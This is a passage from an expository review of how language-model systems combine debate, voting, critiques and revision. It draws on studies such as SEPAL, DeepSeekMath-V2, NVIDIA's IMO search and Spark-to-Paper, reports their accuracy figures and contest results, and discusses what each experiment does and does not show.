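Even if debate and voting have the same average accuracy, a system could gain by using debate only on the questions where it does better. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, looked for a way to identify those questions. They limited a single answer, a vote over three answers and a two-agent debate to 960 generated tokens each. In the debate, the agents criticised each other's answers and revised their own, and a moderator gave the verdict.

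On 300 questions that require combining several facts, debate with Llama 3.1 8B corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers and changed 37 of its right answers to wrong ones. With Ministral 3 8B, debate corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 33 right answers to wrong ones. The next table groups these changes by how many of the three votes agreed.

| The three votes | Llama: corrected | Llama: spoiled | Ministral: corrected | Ministral: spoiled |
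|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 17 | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Two the same | 14 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| All different | 16 | 2 | 14 | 9 |

Debate was worthwhile only when all three votes differed, largely because few answers were right in those cases, so debate could make few of them wrong. But two-thirds of Llama's corrections came on questions where at least two votes agreed, and the votes gave no way to distinguish those questions from the ones where debate did harm. Debating only when all three votes differed raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, which could be chance. Choosing whichever method was right on each question would have raised it by about 14 points.

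Even under the shared limit, Llama's debates used a median of 518 tokens on these questions, while its votes used 26. On school mathematics, Llama's accuracy was 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with voting. Debate may have done worse because each debater had only 192 tokens for its opening solution.

Hu and colleagues also tried self-critique as a low-compute way to decide when to debate. They took the 127 questions on which Llama's three votes agreed, asked it for one reason its answer might be wrong, and then asked whether to change or keep the answer. Llama changed all 127 answers, including 66 that were right, so the critique contained no information about which answers needed more work. The prompt required a reason for doubt, so the result may reflect the wording more than the model's judgement, as with the request to "find problems" in earlier experiments.

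### A private critic for each author

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEPAL*, report a clearer benefit from critiques. Their system has three teams, each with an author and a critic built on the same small model. One team answers directly, another relies on evidence, and the third solves the question again and checks the alternatives. Each author revises four times using its own critic's feedback and never sees the other teams' work. Only the three final answers go to a vote, and if they all differ, the system uses the direct team's answer.

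The author and critic models had extra training on questions with known answers. Each critic learned to prefer feedback that led its author model to revise correctly more often, as estimated from ten attempts per piece of feedback. The table compares the vote before feedback with the vote after four revisions, averaged over five sets of questions. The last column gives the gain when the critic was the original model without this training, which is closer to ordinary self-critique.

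| Model | Before feedback | After four revisions | Gain | Gain with untrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3% | 76.9% | +4.6 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.0% | 77.2% | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.7% | 72.5% | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 75.4% | 80.9% | +5.5 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.6% | 74.0% | +4.4 | +3.2 |
| Average | 72.6% | 76.3% | +3.7 | +3.4 |

Accuracy rose for every model, even with an untrained critic. Both accuracy columns use a vote among three answers, so voting does not explain the difference. The first revision brought 89% of the average gain, changing 6.5% of all answers from wrong to right and 3.2% from right to wrong. By the fourth revision, these shares had risen to 7.8% and 4.1%, increases of 1.3 and 0.9 percentage points.

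When each reviser's critiques are kept private, a false objection can mislead only one of the three, and the other two can outvote it, whereas a shared objection can mislead them all and decide the vote. The earlier calculation, in which voting over three revisions cut the regression rate from 5% to 0.7%, depends on this kind of independence. Revisers with private critiques also don't have to reconcile incompatible requests or read a long list.

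Separating the teams cannot remove the errors they share from using the same model. All three teams gave the same answer on 70% of questions, and when two teams agreed, they were wrong about 18% of the time. At least one team was right on 86% of questions, but the vote chose a right answer on only 76%.

The experiment does not show whether critiques were the best use of the computation. According to the method description, each team makes five author calls and four critic calls, so the revised answers take 27 calls and the unrevised ones take three. Ren and colleagues did not test revision without a critique or a vote over 27 independent answers. They also did not test the same teams with shared critiques, which would show whether keeping critiques private matters. Before feedback, Llama's three trained authors scored below a single answer from the original model (73.9%), so part of Llama's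 gain may be recovery from a poor start.

### Texts that cannot be counted

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. A program can detect that three of five solutions end in 28, but five reports on the same subject will all differ, so none is the most common.

Choi and colleagues tried debate on summaries of 30 news articles. The best agent's score for word overlap with a reference summary rose from 27.6 before debate to 28.3 after three rounds, and a related score hardly changed. They did not compare debate with voting, and they needed the reference summaries to identify the best agent. They suggest voting on texts by grouping those that mean the same thing and treating the largest group as the majority, but they did not test this.

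Voting can sometimes settle part of a text. If three versions of the Suez paragraph give the year as 1869, 1869 and 1896, a program can choose 1869. But voting can't decide how much space shipping deserves. A judge model can instead choose among whole texts, though it may choose badly, as Mirzaei's smaller models did. For video captions, choosing among new drafts this way worked better than critiques, while critiques worked better for realistic audits.

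Criticism also has an advantage on long texts that it lacks on short answers. Suppose a report should make ten points, and each draft has an independent 70% chance of making each one. Only 2.8% of drafts will make all ten, and the chance that at least one of 16 drafts does is about 37%. Choosing one draft also discards the good parts of the others. A revision can add the missing points to a draft that makes seven, if the critic can identify them and the reviser keeps the original seven.

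## Reports from systems built on many critiques

Some systems that solve olympiad problems write thousands of critiques for a single problem. The fullest account of one is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It describes a model trained to write, criticise and revise mathematical proofs. The proofs are in ordinary language, so a program cannot check them, and a majority vote cannot choose among them.

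### Training a critic that does not invent faults

DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A model learned by reinforcement learning to write a critique of each proof that ended in a score. If the critique had the required format, its reward was:

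reward = 1 − |critic's score − mathematician's score|

This reward does not depend on the critique's content. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because its third step divides by zero. A critic that misses this error but objects to the seventh step, which is correct, still earns the full reward if it gives the proof a 0. A reviser that trusted this critique would rewrite the seventh step and leave the error in the third.

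DeepSeek trained a second critic to check the first critic's critiques. Mathematicians scored critiques on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score given to the proof, and the second critic learned to predict the mathematicians' scores. DeepSeek then multiplied the first critic's reward by the second critic's score, so the first critic no longer gained by inventing faults. On proofs kept out of training, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The second critic also supplied these quality scores, and the first critic had been trained to score well with it, so part of the rise may reflect how the second critic scores rather than better critiques.

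The model that writes the proofs also needed training to judge its own work. When it had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. DeepSeek put 76% of the weight in this model's reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment.

Many critiques also helped to label new proofs for training. The second critic checked each critique that reported a fault several times, and the critique counted only if a majority of those checks confirmed it. If enough confirmed critiques gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no reported fault survived the checks, the proof received a score of 1. The result depends mostly on whether a reported fault is real, not on how many critics noticed it, so this method can keep a fault that an agreement filter would drop. It fully replaced human labelling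 in the last two rounds of training.

### One critique per revision

For the hardest problems, the finished model plays every role in a long search:

1. It writes 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques in all.
2. The system ranks the proofs by their average score and takes the 64 best.
3. It picks 8 critiques of each proof at random, preferring those that report faults.
4. The model writes one revision for each pair of proof and critique, which makes 512 revisions.
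5. The revisions join the competition for the top 64 places, and the search repeats for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

The system pools 64 critiques to score a proof, but each revision sees only one. As with the private critics in *SEPAL*, the reviser never has to reconcile conflicting advice, and a falsely reported fault can spoil only some of the revisions. In the fault-counting illustration, a single revision that acts on eight critiques gains 0.17 points, while the best of eight separate revisions, picked by a perfect judge, gains 2.44. Real judges are imperfect, but averaging 64 scores should remove much of their random error. But the method needs many critiques, since giving 64 to each of 512 revisions takes 32,768 in one round.

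The stopping rule is very strict because a proof must pass all 64 checks. If a critic wrongly objected to a correct proof 5% of the time, and its errors were independent, the proof would pass only 4% of the time. At a 1% error rate, it would pass 53% of the time. The rule is therefore practical only with a critic that rarely objects to correct proofs, which may be why the second critic mattered so much. A flawed proof that each check misses 90% of the time would pass about once in 850 attempts, again assuming independent errors. But if every check has the same blind spot, 64 checks are no more likely to catch the flaw than one.

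Shao and colleagues also tested plain sequential revision on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model assessed and revised its own proof until it gave itself full marks or reached the limit on attempts. Average quality rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. However, DeepSeek scored the proofs with its own critic, which it had also used to train the proof writer.

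### Contest results and newer models

Mathematicians graded the contest proofs. The search solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, worth 35 of 42 points, and earned 73.8% at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. All three contests took place before DeepSeek released the model, so some of the problems could have been in its training data.

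By the second half of 2026, the best models no longer needed such a search to solve olympiad problems. Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFyn Technical Report*, tested five models on the 2026 IMO, whose problems appeared after the models' training ended. They ran each model both in its developer's standard coding agent and in AutoFyn, a system that plans, builds, reviews and revises over many rounds. For proofs, AutoFyn also looks for counterexamples in small cases and checks algebra with software.

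| Model | Ordinary coding agent | AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |

The comparison with DeepSeek's 35 points is rough because the contests and graders differ, but two models did better without AutoFyn's review loop. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu also got perfect scores. Costs have also fallen sharply. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-agent maker Cline, reports that the small model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, for about 12 cents.

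AutoFyn helped the weaker models most, although none of the three weakest solved Problem 3 in any of 18 runs. Hasan and colleagues don't attribute the gains to review and revision. AutoFyn also differs from the coding agents in how long it runs, which tools it has, what it can look up and how it divides the work.

### The same search with small models

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller version of DeepSeek's search. The search starts with 8 solutions, checks each one four times and runs for up to six rounds. The reviser receives feedback from the checks that gave the lowest scores. This should pass on more real faults than choosing checks at random, but it also makes the reviser more likely to receive invented ones.

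Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on short-answer problems from a November 2025 student competition. A single attempt was right 39.8% of the time, while the critique search was right 57.5% of the time. Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA), which combines solutions without writing critiques, reached 66.3%. They then trained the model to summarise its reasoning and continue from the summary. When it did this within each search, the critique search rose to 74.6% and RSA to 75.4%, so most of the gap between them disappeared once the model wrote better solutions.

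RSA also did slightly better on proofs when Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, tried both methods with a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained to write proofs. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) explains that in RSA the model writes a pool of proofs, then repeatedly replaces the pool with new proofs, each merging a few old ones chosen at random. At the end, it compares the proofs in pairs until one remains.

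| Method | Average grade | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40.0% | 94,000 |
| Summarise and continue | 44.0% | 237,000 |
| DeepSeek's critique search | 54.0% | 1,606,000 |
| RSA | 56.9% | 2,046,000 |

RSA's lead of 2.9 points is small compared with the variation between its runs, and it used 27% more tokens. Still, a method without written critiques matched the critique search, so much of the search's gain may come from repeated attempts and selection. Qu and colleagues did not test the obvious control of having the model write about 17 separate proofs, using the same number of tokens, and choose one. A person who read some of the proofs found that the critique search helped mainly when the first attempt contained a serious but fixable mistake.

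### Eight critiques in one prompt

For the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA built a larger search system similar to DeepSeek's. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) documents it unusually well. The system uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the public model, one with further training on example proofs and critiques, and one trained by reinforcement learning. They write 384 proofs for each problem. The two specially trained versions then give each proof 16 critiques with scores. Unlike DeepSeek's reviser, NVIDIA's receives up to eight critiques of a proof at once. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches within the same system.

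The official graders gave the system 30 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. It solved four problems, and for three of them the selected proof came from the first round, before any revision. Critiques helped to select those three proofs but did not improve them, so revision improved at most one of the four solutions. After the contest, the system kept working on Problem 6 and found a better proof in its eighth round, which independent mathematicians scored 4 out of 7.

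Revision mattered more in NVIDIA's tests on 30 other problems. In the first three columns below, one version of the model wrote, criticised and revised all the proofs, so the critiques were self-generated. Each number is a count of the problems for which the critics had accepted a proof.

| After round | Public model | Reinforcement learning | Trained on examples | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
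| 1 (no revision) | 5 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 23 |
| 4 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 24 |
| 8 | 23 | 23 | 21 | 25 |

These gains are mostly real. A panel of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) graded the 23 proofs from the reinforcement-learning version and gave them 152 out of 161 points.

Later rounds also bring more attempts, but writing more proofs seems to have helped less than revising. In another test with the reinforcement-learning version, doubling the first-round proofs from 128 to 256 raised the number of accepted problems from 13 to 14. One round of 128 revisions had raised it from 7 to 12. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and acceptance rules, and the doubling test started with more problems solved. It is still the best evidence from these working systems that revising can work better than starting again. It doesn't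 show how much the critiques contributed, because Moshkov and colleagues never had the model revise without them.

### Requiring every critic to agree

Moshkov and colleagues also measured how the rule for combining verdicts affects errors. They used 300 proofs from their tests, many of them hard to judge, and counted a proof as correct if the jury gave it full marks.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
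|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Version trained on examples, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both versions, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

NVIDIA required all 16 critics to agree that a proof was correct, although this rejected four out of five correct proofs. Wrongly accepting a proof ends the search, but a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool, where a later round can revise it and the system can still submit it at the end. The same rule would filter individual comments poorly, because a real fault that the critics often miss would almost never reach the reviser.

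Two imperfect proofs received full marks in every judgement. One had a minor formal gap. The other relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample disproved its answer. Three versions of the model had each judged each proof eight times, so combining the 24 verdicts differently could not have caught the errors without also rejecting correct proofs.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests another way to divide the checking. Its method rewrites a proof as a series of self-contained blocks and checks each one separately. Without the separate checks, the method performed worse but still beat a single judge. Judging each step of the original proof separately, with about the same number of calls, also performed worse than the full method, so the number of checks alone does not explain the gain. The experiment measured only how well the system finds errors,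 not whether its findings lead to better revisions.

### Trying to refute each criticism

Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spark-to-Paper*, filter criticisms before revising a much less tidy kind of text. Their system runs inside the coding assistant Claude Code and produces whole research papers, including the experiments. Several reviewers work separately on different aspects of a draft. Each must quote the passage it objects to, and the system then tries to refute the objection in three ways:

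- The problem may not be there.
- The paper may already deal with it elsewhere.
- It may lie outside what the paper set out to do.

The reviser receives only the objections that survive, and reviewing continues until a round yields no new ones. The second question targets a mistake that scientists noticed in AI reviews, where the reviewer says something is missing from the paper when it is there.

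Human raters who did not know the source of the objections judged 42 of 57 (74%) to be real problems. Qian and colleagues give no figure for the same reviewers without the refutation step, so it is unclear how much that step contributed. If the 57 are typical of the objections that reach the reviser, about one in four changes responds to a problem that doesn't exist.

They did test the system with whole layers of checking removed, using 36 unsupported claims they had planted in the source material. When it wrote the draft in one pass, the system caught 5 of them. Adding automatic checks, such as whether each number traces back to data, raised this to 25. Adding a self-review after each edit raised it to 29, and adding the separate reviewers with their refutation step raised it to 33. The last two gains are small enough to be chance, and the test measured how many claims were caught, not whether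 the paper improved.

Sometimes a system runs an experiment, decides that the result doesn't support its hypothesis, changes the method and reaches the same conclusion, over and over. Qian and colleagues call this a "self-refutation loop" and stop it after seven cycles. The system then writes a failure report and starts again from a different idea. The criticism may be correct every time, since changing the method can't make a false hypothesis true.

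### Variants that failed

Builders usually publish the system that worked, so a reader who sees only finished systems will overestimate how often combining many critiques helps. Qu and colleagues tried two other search methods, one based on self-checking, and give no result beyond saying that they "helped only modestly". In *Spark-to-Paper*, only research directions that produced supporting evidence become papers.

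Moshkov and colleagues are an exception. They describe several changes that failed to improve their search, and they tested most of them from the same starting proofs:

- **Shared lessons.** The model summarised what it could learn from all the attempts at a problem and their critiques, and every reviser read the summary. After two rounds of revision this version had accepted proofs for 31 of 51 problems, compared with 29 for the ordinary search. After nine rounds it had 42, compared with 44.
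- **Merging proofs.** The reviser read four different proofs and combined their useful parts. After one round, both this method and ordinary revision had accepted proofs for 22 of 47 problems, and 21 of those were the same.
- **Fewer checks.** Three critiques per proof, instead of up to 64, decided which 32 proofs to keep. In 44% of the problems that the full search later solved by revision, this quick selection threw away the very proof that led to the solution.

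The shared lessons are the closest thing in these systems to a test of aggregated feedback. They seem to have helped early and then stopped helping. A difference of two problems could be chance. If the decline is real, one possible reason is that revisers who all read the same summary try similar ideas, as debaters do after reading the same answers.

The quick selection shows that having many critiques helped keep promising proofs in the search. An early proof can be wrong and still contain the idea that solves the problem, but three noisy verdicts often rank it too low to be kept. This benefit comes from pooling scores, so it would remain even if the reviser never read the critiques. To measure what the text of the critiques adds, someone would have to run the same search twice, with the same pool, scores and number of revisions, and in one run replace each critique with a plain request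 to improve the proof.
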